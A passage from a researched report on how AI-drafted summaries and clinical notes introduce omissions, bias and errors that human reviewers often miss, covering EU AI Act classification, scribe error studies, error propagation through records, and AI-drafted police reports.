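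That last proposal would settle the ambiguity in Article 6(3) in favour of the cautious reading, and would probably bring Marta's summariser back into the high-risk class. But a provider would have to predict, before its first sale, how much case handlers will rely on the summaries. Providers could test this with a trial group of officials, but that costs money, and the results might not apply to a busier office.

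According to CADE, CDT Europe also thinks several of the exclusions, including some in welfare and migration, rest on too narrow a reading of Annex III. For example, the European Commission does not count tax remission as a public benefit, even though it may support people financially. CDT Europe wants systems that administer tax credits to be covered where these affect access to social support. It also asks the Commission to explain when a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities. CDT Europe has since gained a formal role in the Act's governance. Uuk reports that on 16 November the AI Act Advisory Forum elected CDT Europe's deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, as one of two co-chairs. The other, Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial views.

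DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, wants the opposite change. It argues that human oversight should generally keep a system out of the high-risk class. It also asks for a clearer definition of "material influence" and for sector-specific examples of what is and isn't high-risk. The request for a definition is reasonable, since the Commission uses the term to decide many of its examples but mostly repeats the Act's own explanation of it. The oversight proposal would be simple for companies to apply, and it would exempt many tools whose output a competent person actually checks. But providers of high-risk systems already have to design them for human oversight, so a provider could escape the other requirements, such as testing and documentation, by promising to meet this one.

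## What human reviewers catch and miss

The European Commission's draft exempts the summariser in Marta's benefits office partly because a case handler can check its output. Biro and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors each worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four.

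epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts to patients exactly as the software wrote them. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. The sample of twenty doctors and four errors is too small to give a precise rate. But these were qualified people reviewing short texts in their own field. If they miss anything like two thirds of the errors, having a reviewer is not a good enough reason to call a tool harmless.

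### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, and anchoring could explain these misses. In anchoring, people who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, whether it came from a machine or a person. Marta's appeals officer read the interview note before her appeal, so the note could have acted as an anchor even if a colleague had typed it. A label saying that software wrote the note might have made the officer more suspicious, but the officer would still have read the note first.

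*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Even they misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, though they could see the images throughout.

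Deferring to a tool can improve decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely. Wrong advice pushed the participants' accuracy below their level without AI. Someone who relies on a mostly accurate tool will therefore do well on most cases and badly on the few where the tool is wrong and a human check was supposed to help.

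### Three kinds of fault

Some kinds of fault are also easier to find than others. Suppose the summary had falsely stated that Marta's flat was on the ground floor. The handler would know from the sentence what to look up, and could find the mistake by checking one passage of the transcript or remembering the interview reasonably well.

By contrast, the handler would discover the omission of the two days in bed only by reading the whole transcript. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal drafting. A lawyer can catch a fabricated citation by looking it up in a database, but can discover a missing precedent only by redoing the research the tool was meant to do.

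A summary can also shift the emphasis even when every sentence in it is true. "Marta manages the stairs, though she rests for two days afterwards" and "Climbing the stairs puts Marta in bed for two days" report the same facts, but a handler would probably picture her mobility differently from each. A reviewer who checks either sentence against the transcript will find no mistake. To notice the shift, the reviewer needs the full source and some idea of how else it could have been summarized.

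AI checkers also have trouble catching omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted error and had AI checkers score both against the transcript. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. A repeat with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave 0.95 to 0.96 for added or altered statements and 0.55 to 0.68 for missing facts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI reviewers together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

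There is little evidence that the same is true of people. Fox and colleagues point out that Biro's doctors rarely caught either omissions or factual mistakes, and caught both about equally often, though that comparison rests on only four drafts. Doctors can also tell from their medical training that a reply lacks an important warning, whereas a handler could not work out from benefits law that Marta spent two days in bed. Some users do notice gaps. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave mostly positive feedback on AI summaries of patients' charts, and the inaccuracies they reported more often involved missing or confusing information than invention. But in one serious case of invention, a summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when it was "moderate".

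Omissions may also make up a growing share of the faults as models improve. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared AI answers about cancer research papers with experts' answers. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, invented or distorted anything in its 75 answers. But 67 of GPT-5's answers and 68 of Gemini's left out something the experts had included. The experts also left things out, and 62 of GPT-5's answers and 51 of Gemini's added information that the papers supported and the experts had not mentioned. Many of these omissions were presumably matters of taste. Still, if false statements become rare while omissions stay common, a reviewer who only checks each sentence against the source will catch a shrinking share of the faults.

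### Shifts of emphasis in care records and research summaries

The clearest evidence of shifted emphasis comes from social care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took descriptions of the care needs of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Four language models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Because the versions were otherwise identical, any systematic difference between summaries of men and women had to come from the model.

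Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women. Google's Gemma used about 5% more terms for physical health and about 8% more for mental health when the person was a man. It used the word "complex", typically about medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". Gemma also tended to write that a man was "unable" to do something and that a woman managed "despite" her limitations.

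Invented details explain almost none of this pattern. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added one that wasn't in the record. A care manager who checked the woman's summary line by line would therefore find nothing false in it. To see the pattern, the manager would have to compare it with Gemma's summary for a man with the same record, which nobody produces in ordinary work.

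The average differences are modest, and Rickman did not test whether care workers would give women less help. Assessing people in person should correct some of the first impression, but Rickman doubts it would correct all of it. The study used small 2024 versions of Gemma and Llama 3 on records of at most 500 words, so its results may not hold for current models working on a file that covers decades.

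Research summaries tend to leave out the limits of findings. One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two doses, "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" among young people with type 2 diabetes. In Llama 3.3's summary, the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped quantities, used the present tense for a past result or recommended an action.

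By that standard, 20 of 100 medical abstracts already had generalised conclusions, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told the model not to introduce inaccuracies, 80 of its summaries had generalised conclusions. For full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in AI summaries as in expert-written summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The standard is strict, because changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" is enough to count, and few doctors would prescribe differently because of that change. The dulaglutide summary is more worrying, because a doctor who read only that summary would not learn the doses or how long the trial lasted.

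Summaries by Claude models did not generalise significantly more than the original texts, and Llama 3 showed no gender gap in Rickman's study. So the choice of model matters a lot, but someone reading one summary at a time can't tell a better model from a worse one. An office would have to test the tools on many cases before buying, and the AI Act does not require the provider of an exempted tool to have run such tests.

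### Whether AI text changes what readers decide

Altered emphasis does harm only if it changes what readers do. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. But the researchers had deliberately picked summaries that changed the tone drastically, for example from negative to positive. An earlier version of the research, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found a reversal from negative to positive in only about 2% of summaries of product reviews. Milder changes, such as from positive to neutral, were much more common. A reversed summary can therefore sway readers,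 but most summaries should have a much smaller effect.

Two experiments with analyses registered in advance suggest that AI summaries influence the people who read them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that, among 2,004 people shown mock search results on disputed public issues, those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position, including on which policies they would support. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied Amazon's review summaries with 278 people, who said they preferred other customers' reviews but often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. If case handlers are like these shoppers, a handler's sincere assurance that a summary made no difference is weak evidence that it didn't.

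A medical experiment in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to high-stakes work. Medical students reviewed 100 cases presented in three forms: the original description, a conversation between two AI agents playing doctor and patient, and an AI summary of the patient's answers. No student saw the same case twice. With the summaries, students recommended that patients look after themselves at home over 30% more often than with the originals, and recommended tests, referrals and other resources about 20% less.

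The summary may not have been the main cause. The simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, one sentence at a time, so information could be lost before anyone summarised it. The conversations alone also shifted the students' choices. The researchers did not measure which recommendations were correct, so the students may have been too cautious with the originals. The experiment does show that the form in which a case is presented can change what trained people recommend, even when nobody suggests a recommendation to them.

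*Remembered as Brief* (2026) provides contrary evidence. AI assistants gave shortened answers that left out important information, and an AI model then made a plan based on each answer. The share of harmful plans rose from 20% to at most 23%, but the model could fill the gaps from its own knowledge. A human or AI reader can do that for general medical facts, but not for information that only Marta had.

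### Compared with what people write

Notes written by people are not a reliable standard either. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of acted and simulated consultations with their transcripts, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Notes averaged about 11 discrepancies in one collection, where missing facts were the most common problem, and 7 in the other. Human judges might have dismissed some of these discrepancies.

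In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health*, clinicians rated the AI summary above a colleague's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it left out less. The raters also showed that careful checking can catch errors. According to one AI summary, a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was worsening. A rater checked the full record and found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well, and that the relevant blood test had not yet taken place.

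A benefits office that gives up its summariser may therefore end up with notes that omit just as much. But human notes vary with the writer, while a model with a bias like Gemma's applies it to every file. Hurried human writing also has visible flaws, and a missing word gives a reader a reason to check the source that polished text does not. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists associated clumsy grammar and missing words with human authors, and an absence of mistakes with AI.

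### Why checking weakens

Thorough checking finds fewer faults per hour as a tool gets better. Suppose one summary in 50 contains a serious fault and comparing a summary with its transcript takes ten minutes. A handler who never misses anything will spend over eight hours, on average, for each fault found. If the tool improves to one fault in 200 summaries, that rises to over 33 hours. In an office with a backlog, those hours are hard to justify, and handlers will probably start to skim without anyone deciding that they should.

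A tool can also save less time than a proper check takes. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message. A doctor who spent an extra half a minute comparing the draft with the patient's record would be slower than without the tool. According to *One note in three* (2026), AI scribes let clinicians produce so many notes that it becomes hard to keep sign-off a real check.

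A good track record makes people less careful, and reviewers tend to overestimate the track record. The radiologists in Dratsch's study all saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, so the experiment can't show how much those ten added to their trust. In daily work, reviewers learn only about the faults they notice. If six summaries in 100 are faulty and a handler misses two thirds of the faulty ones, as the doctors in Biro's study did, the handler will remember two bad summaries and think the fault rate is 2% instead of 6%. Omissions distort this impression the most, because they can stay hidden until someone appeals.

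An approved file doesn't show how carefully it was reviewed. Marta's handler looked the page over and approved it, but the file would look the same if the handler had compared every line with the transcript and found nothing to change. A signature shows who accepted a text and when, and making that person answerable for it may encourage care, but it doesn't show that they opened the source. Edits are not much better evidence of careful review, because a doctor can rewrite the greeting of a message and overlook a wrong dose two lines below.

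### From the laboratory to daily work

Researchers who plant errors know exactly what a reviewer should have found, but they have to plant many to get a result. Four of Biro's 18 drafts were faulty, and so were 12 of Dratsch's last 40 suggestions. Few offices would keep a tool that failed so often, and reviewers might be less alert than the participants were when faults are rarer. But doctors at work often know the patient, can ask a colleague and face consequences if they are wrong. The first difference could raise the miss rate and the others could lower it, so a miss rate of two thirds in a simulation can't be used to estimate the rate in a clinic. It is even less useful for estimating the rate in a benefits office, because none of these experiments tested officials who decide claims.

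Studies of real clinics are less discouraging. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that pilots elsewhere also found low use, and that drafts almost always needed editing before they were sent. These clinicians were clearly not approving whatever the software produced. But they could reject a draft for being too long without finding an error in it, and usage figures do not show how many of the drafts they sent were wrong.

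*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted with the consultation. They did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the groups either. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but weaker evidence about mistakes, because a comparison of whole groups could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor adopted a wrong assessment.

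Reply drafts are also easier to do without than summaries. A doctor who distrusts a draft can delete it and answer the patient's message, which is usually short and still on the screen. But a handler who distrusts a summary has to read the transcript of a forty-minute interview, which in Marta's office was no longer available after ninety days.

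## How an error in a clinical note reaches later care

The next doctor to treat a patient starts from the previous doctor's note. Referral letters repeat parts of it, and billing staff and AI systems use it too. Many of these notes now begin as drafts by AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. Researchers have examined the drafts closely but have rarely traced what happens to an error after the doctor signs the note.

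### From the microphone to the signed note

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes how AI-drafted clinical notes are usually produced. A microphone records the consultation, and speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript that marks who is speaking. A large language model condenses the transcript into a draft under headings such as history, examination and plan, sometimes also using the patient's existing record. The clinician edits and approves the draft, and the signed version goes into the electronic record. The same recording can also produce a referral letter and a letter to the patient, so one mistake in the transcript may reach several documents.

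Speech recognition makes few mistakes on average. In a test of ten systems on narrated orthodontic records, the best commercial one got 5.4% of words wrong, compared with about 6% for professional transcribers. But these averages count every word equally, even though losing a "not" matters more than losing a "well". One system in that test changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Speech recognition also often drops or mishears "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question. It makes more mistakes with background noise, several speakers and non-native English, and O'Kane and colleagues report higher error rates for Black patients than for white ones.

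Some of these mistakes are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft in Dutch in which the heart drug nebivolol became "patient rapporteert geen lol" ("patient reports no fun"), which any doctor would notice. The error about ten minutes with the facemask is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary instruction.

Drafting adds different errors because the language model selects what goes in the note and how definite each statement is. In one example from *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial scribes, a clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately changed to a wrist brace. The note recorded the thumb splint as applied. Another note listed a heart tracing as done that day when the clinic still had to arrange it. Two of the scribes recorded examination findings for telephone consultations, where nobody could have examined the patient. A later doctor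 will probably trust a rash that a colleague observed more than one that a patient described by telephone.

AI scribes also miss what nobody says aloud. Maxim Topaz, an AI researcher at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner that notes tend to lack physical findings the clinician notices but doesn't mention. The clinician has to add those from memory.

### When the conversation was already wrong

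An AI scribe can also record someone else's mistake. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), three medical students acted out five scripted consultations as a Spanish-speaking patient, an English-speaking clinician and an interpreter. The interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. Of the two AI scribes tested, one repeated 11 of the errors (55%) in its notes and the other repeated 12 (60%).

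One scribe repeated eight out of ten of the interpreter's errors about what the patient had said, and the other repeated all ten. When the interpreter misreported the clinician's words, the scribes repeated three and two out of ten errors, respectively. The scribes may handle English better than Spanish, or give the clinician's speech more weight. They also sometimes corrected the interpreter's errors. One scribe's note included a patient's wheezing that the interpreter had left out, presumably because the software picked it up from the Spanish.

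One patient said in Spanish that they didn't hear well and sometimes had a ringing in the right ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing. One scribe then wrote that the patient had ringing "with no other hearing problems", although the patient had reported poor hearing. A clinician who speaks no Spanish would probably not have caught the error when checking the draft, because they had heard only about the ringing and the note would match their memory of the consultation.

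Rabotin and colleagues counted unsupported denials like this one as carried errors. Excluding them lowers the rates to 45% and 55%. Because the experiment used 20 scripted errors and recorded audio, it can't show how often this happens in clinics. It also measured only drafts that no clinician had edited.

### What the error studies measured

*One note in three* also examined only drafts. Its three scribes produced 565 notes from 142 consultations, some recorded with actors and some scripted for the study. AI reviewers searched the notes for errors, then tried to refute each one they found. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. But when one of the reviewing models applied a more lenient standard of proof to a sample of 115 notes, the share with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. An error rate for scribes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the reviewers counted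 as an error.

In a study published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026, Reddy and colleagues compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote from recordings of the same five standardised primary care visits (University of Washington, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing their origin, and the clinicians' notes scored higher for every visit. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes' 20.3 (HealthDay, *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes*, 2026). The scores for a heart failure visit were much closer, at 38.4 for the clinicians and 32.8 for the scribes, according to epocrates.

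Some recordings were deliberately difficult, with background noise or a speaker wearing a mask. The clinicians also wrote without the pressures of a real clinic. Most importantly, the study compared finished human notes with raw AI drafts, which a clinician is supposed to correct before anyone relies on them.

Other comparisons are more favourable to AI scribes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real outpatient appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.06 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, mainly because the AI notes were more thorough and better organised, although they scored slightly lower on accuracy. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI scribes did about as well as human scribes for adults but worse for children. The gap in Reddy's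 study may therefore reflect its recordings and choice of products as much as the performance of AI scribes in general.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful figures on errors in real care. Thirty-one doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of its 7,545 drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that posed a serious risk if nobody corrected it, such as an instruction the doctor had never given to start aspirin for ankle pain. About two thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem.

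The doctors had been in the room, so they knew better than any outside reviewer what the note should contain. But they were volunteers, and they could not report the omission of something they had forgotten themselves. The 5.3% figure is for drafts, and doctors presumably corrected the dangerous errors they reported. In separate data on 960 notes, 14.9% went into the record unedited, though some of those may not have needed any edits.

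*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is based on comments that doctors in a large US hospital system typed into their scribe app. The app had covered 50,123 consultations by 470 doctors, but only 55 of the doctors left comments, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467. Of the safety-related comments, 18.5% concerned wrong medication names, doses or instructions. This figure cannot be converted into the share of notes with such errors, because the 415 doctors who left no comments may have seen no errors or may have fixed them without telling anyone. The comments do show that medication errors occur in ordinary use, outside scripted tests.

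Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, come closest to measuring signed notes. They compared AI drafts with the final versions in 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40% of the edited passages, and medication in 27.3%. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. These clinicians were correcting content as well as style. But the researchers did not compare the final notes with what the patient and doctor had said, so the study cannot show which errors the clinicians missed.

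None of these studies followed patients to find out whether an error harmed them.

### Where a signed note goes next

Copying spread errors through health records long before AI scribes existed. Doctors often "copy forward", starting a new note from an old one and changing what is different. This saves time and keeps the patient's history together, but it also carries old mistakes into a note with a new date and another signature. *One note in three* cites research from 2010 that found 54% to 78% duplication across successive notes in hospital records. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, describe scribes as another way for errors to enter a system that already repeats them.

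Suppose the clinician signs the note about the patient with the ringing ear. The referral letter to a specialist repeats that the patient has no other hearing problems. If the specialist tests the patient's hearing anyway, the error ends there. If the patient never gets that appointment, a different doctor may copy the statement into a new note months later. Anyone who opens the record after that finds two notes that agree, much as Marta's appeals officer found a letter that agreed with the interview note it was based on.

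Whether later care corrects an error depends partly on the kind of error. A routine hearing test can catch a mistaken record of hearing loss, but doctors have good reason not to test a recorded allergy in an emergency. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. If the clinician signs that note and the patient later has a heart attack, the emergency team may withhold aspirin, which will look like good practice because of the recorded allergy.

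Notes also feed lists and databases. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a US National Academies workshop in April 2026, the emergency physician Lee traces an error from a scribe's note to the patient's problem list, then to a disease registry and a hospital's analytics. These systems usually store a diagnosis or a drug as a single entry, without the sentence that explained it. At the same workshop, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany, one of Dai's co-authors, described a patient who had to stop taking tacrolimus because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." If a clinician misses such a line, the next medication list may keep the drug, and another doctor may renew the prescription.

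The workshop was about medical records in disability evaluations for US Social Security. A doctor writes a note to treat a patient, and an official may later read it to decide whether that patient can work. Leaving out a symptom that mattered little for treatment could then cost the patient an income.

### When AI summarises AI

Some hospitals now use AI to summarise long patient records, which already contain text written by other AI tools. Lee warns of "laundered history", in which a summariser treats an earlier error as established fact. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested something close to this with the records of 300 hospital admissions.

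In one experiment, a language model reworded a passage in each patient's record, and a second copy of the reworded record also mentioned a tentative diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the original. A different model read both copies and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. When the planted diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, it appeared in the second summary but not the first in 24.6% of cases. For diagnoses that rarely accompany the illness, the figure was 16.1%. Rates for other summarising models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%, and standard quality scores did not reflect the difference between the summaries.

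The models almost never presented the planted diagnosis as confirmed, though. At most 0.6% of cases contained a summary that did. The experiment therefore supports part of Lee's warning. Errors survive resummarising, but after one round they are almost always still described as possible. Even a possible diagnosis may affect care. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and considered the planted diagnosis unsupported in 14. It reappeared in seven of those summaries, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

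Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when correct-looking AI summaries accumulate in a record. Once AI summaries made up half the text, the next summary's accuracy rating was nearly half a point lower, on a five-point scale, than when the same amount of copied human snippets or standard filler had been added. The effect was modest, about half as large as the normal variation between two runs of the same model. Human text that an AI had only rephrased did no measurable harm, so the drop came from something in the summaries' content rather than their wording.

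These tests used old hospital records with inserted text, and only software processed them. They don't show how a doctor would respond to a stray diagnosis, which might be to dismiss it at once or to order a scan to be safe.

### The case for measuring after the signature

In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue that evaluations have focused on time saved and draft quality, leaving open the main question of whether scribes are safe. They call scribes a "gateway technology" because a scribe determines what enters the record and therefore what later clinicians and AI tools can see. They want researchers to compare patient outcomes when notes are taken with scribes and when they are taken in other ways.

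Sorin and Klang build on this by proposing that researchers follow individual errors. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, researchers should check whether the omission reached the next note, the referral, the orders or an AI summary, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it affected care. Such a study would distinguish errors that matter from those that only look bad in an audit, since a small omission may deprive a specialist of a fact they need, while a dangerous dose harms nobody if the doctor corrects it before signing.

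Both articles are short opinion pieces with no new data on harm, and the research they recommend would be hard to do. To recognise an omission in a signed note, a researcher needs to know what the patient said, but many hospitals' privacy rules favour deleting the recording. Serious harm is rare and usually has several causes, so a study of outcomes would need a great many patients. Tracing errors seems more practical. With patients' consent, a hospital could keep some recordings, compare them with the signed notes, and check the records six months later for the same errors.

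### An illustrative calculation

Until someone does that, only a rough calculation is possible. Suppose scribes draft 10,000 notes for a group of clinics. Every percentage that follows is an assumption. If 5% of the drafts contain a material error, 500 notes are wrong. Clinicians catch 60% of these errors and sign the other 200 notes. If each note has three later uses, the faulty notes feed into 600 uses, and if someone relies on the error in 20% of them, it affects 120 decisions:

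10,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) × 3 × 0.20 = 120

| Input | Assumed | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a material error | 5% | Taylor and colleagues: 5.3% of drafts, counting only errors that doctors rated a serious risk |
| Errors caught before signing | 60% | Nothing direct for scribes. O'Kane and colleagues cite a fall in significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed speech-recognition notes |
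| Later uses per note | 3 | None |
| Uses in which someone relies on the error | 20% | None for clinicians. Liu and colleagues: AI summaries repeated a planted diagnosis in 16.1% or 24.6% of cases |

Only the first input is based on a measurement from real scribe use, and that measurement comes from volunteers at one hospital system. The result is also sensitive to the second input. If clinicians caught only a third of the errors, as the doctors in Biro's simulation did with faulty message drafts, the total would rise to 200 decisions. If they did as well as the reviewers of the speech-recognition notes, it would fall to about 37.

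If the 31.3% from *One note in three* replaced the 5%, the last input would also have to fall, because the larger group of errors includes many that few later doctors would rely on. Without that reduction, the result would be 751 decisions, which is too high. The inputs also affect each other. Doctors may catch the most dangerous errors more often, and each copy of a note creates new uses, while a correction can prevent all later uses of the error.

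An affected decision does not always harm the patient, because a doctor who relies on a wrong note may still choose the right treatment. The 120 affected decisions could also come from as few as 40 notes, since one faulty note can influence three decisions. The calculation mainly shows that a modest error rate can matter at scale, and that nobody has measured the steps between the signature on the note and the later decision.

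### Compared with notes that clinicians write themselves

The 120 decisions would count against scribes only if clinicians' own notes led to fewer, either because they contained fewer serious errors or because those errors spread less widely. Clinicians' notes are far from complete. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which staff had not documented 50.5% of the patient problems they had discussed aloud. As described earlier, Fox and colleagues found at least one material discrepancy in every clinician-written note they examined.

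However, AI and clinicians seem to make different kinds of error. In a direct comparison that O'Kane and colleagues cite, AI left out less than clinicians did but added more irrelevant or invented detail. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a comparison with authors from the scribe company Suki, found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes, as quoted in *One note in three*. A standard that finds hallucinations in a fifth of physicians' notes is probably too broad to show much about danger, but the difference also suggests that AI adds more invented detail. Replacing clinicians' notes with AI scribe notes may therefore mean fewer gaps and more false entries, and which is worse depends on what the next reader needs.

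Scribes also relieve clinicians of paperwork, and this benefit is better supported by evidence than the harm. In the largest survey that O'Kane and colleagues found, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. Most such studies had no control group, so other changes could explain part of the drop. But *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a randomised trial in which two scribes improved doctors' well-being. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out that exhausted clinicians make mistakes too, and scribes could prevent some of those, which a calculation that counts only errors in notes would miss.

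The time saved is modest. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports an estimated saving of about a minute per visit at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system. A multisite study cited in the emergency medicine review found that doctors spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record per eight hours of scheduled appointments. With 20-minute appointments, that is about 34 seconds for each of 24 patients. As with drafted replies to patients, more thorough checking could use up that time.

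Doctors who let a scribe write may also remember less. Medical Economics (2026) reports anecdotes from a UK review about clinicians who did not recognise their own notes or recall the patient at the next visit. If the effect is real, it would remove one of the few checks on a signed note, the doctor's own memory. A doctor who had typed "stop tacrolimus" might notice months later that the drug was still on the list, while one who had only approved a draft might have nothing else to go by.

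## Police reports, asylum summaries and court papers

A police officer who signs an AI-drafted report, like a doctor who signs an AI scribe's note, vouches from memory for words they did not write. But the next doctor to read a note usually wants to help the patient, whereas a prosecutor reads a police report to decide whether to charge someone. Some readers of legal documents, such as defence lawyers, also have a strong reason to look for mistakes and may catch what the signer missed.

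### From body camera to sworn report

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, launched a report-writing tool called Draft One in April 2024. The camera uploads its audio, software transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative in the usual style of a police report. A draft is ready within five minutes of an incident ending, according to Police Magazine.

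The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, investigated Draft One in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. The tool processes only audio, so a draft can't mention a raised fist unless somebody talks about it. The draft includes bracketed placeholders where the officer should add what the microphone missed, but the officer can simply delete them. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that the report matches their own recollection, and pastes the text into the police report. According to the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, the officer also swears that the finished report is true.

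Police reports are generally the only written record of a significant encounter with the police, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Prosecutors use the report to decide on charges, judges may rely on it when setting bail, and defence lawyers read it before advising on a plea. Most convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so in most cases nobody questions the officer in court.

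The law professor Andrew Ferguson warns that AI drafts of police reports could cause a "digital poisoning" of fact-finding by altering the story at its source. A review of his article on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, notes that a police report defines who is the victim and who is the perpetrator, and affects which defences are available. Lawyers also use the report at trial to challenge an officer whose testimony has changed, which is harder if the officer can answer that the wording came from the software.

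People often say "yeah" to show that they are listening, and EFF asks whether the software might record this as agreement or even a confession. EFF does not document a case of this. If it did happen, a prosecutor who read that the suspect "agreed" would have no reason to doubt it without playing the recording.

### Speed, accuracy and the missing drafts

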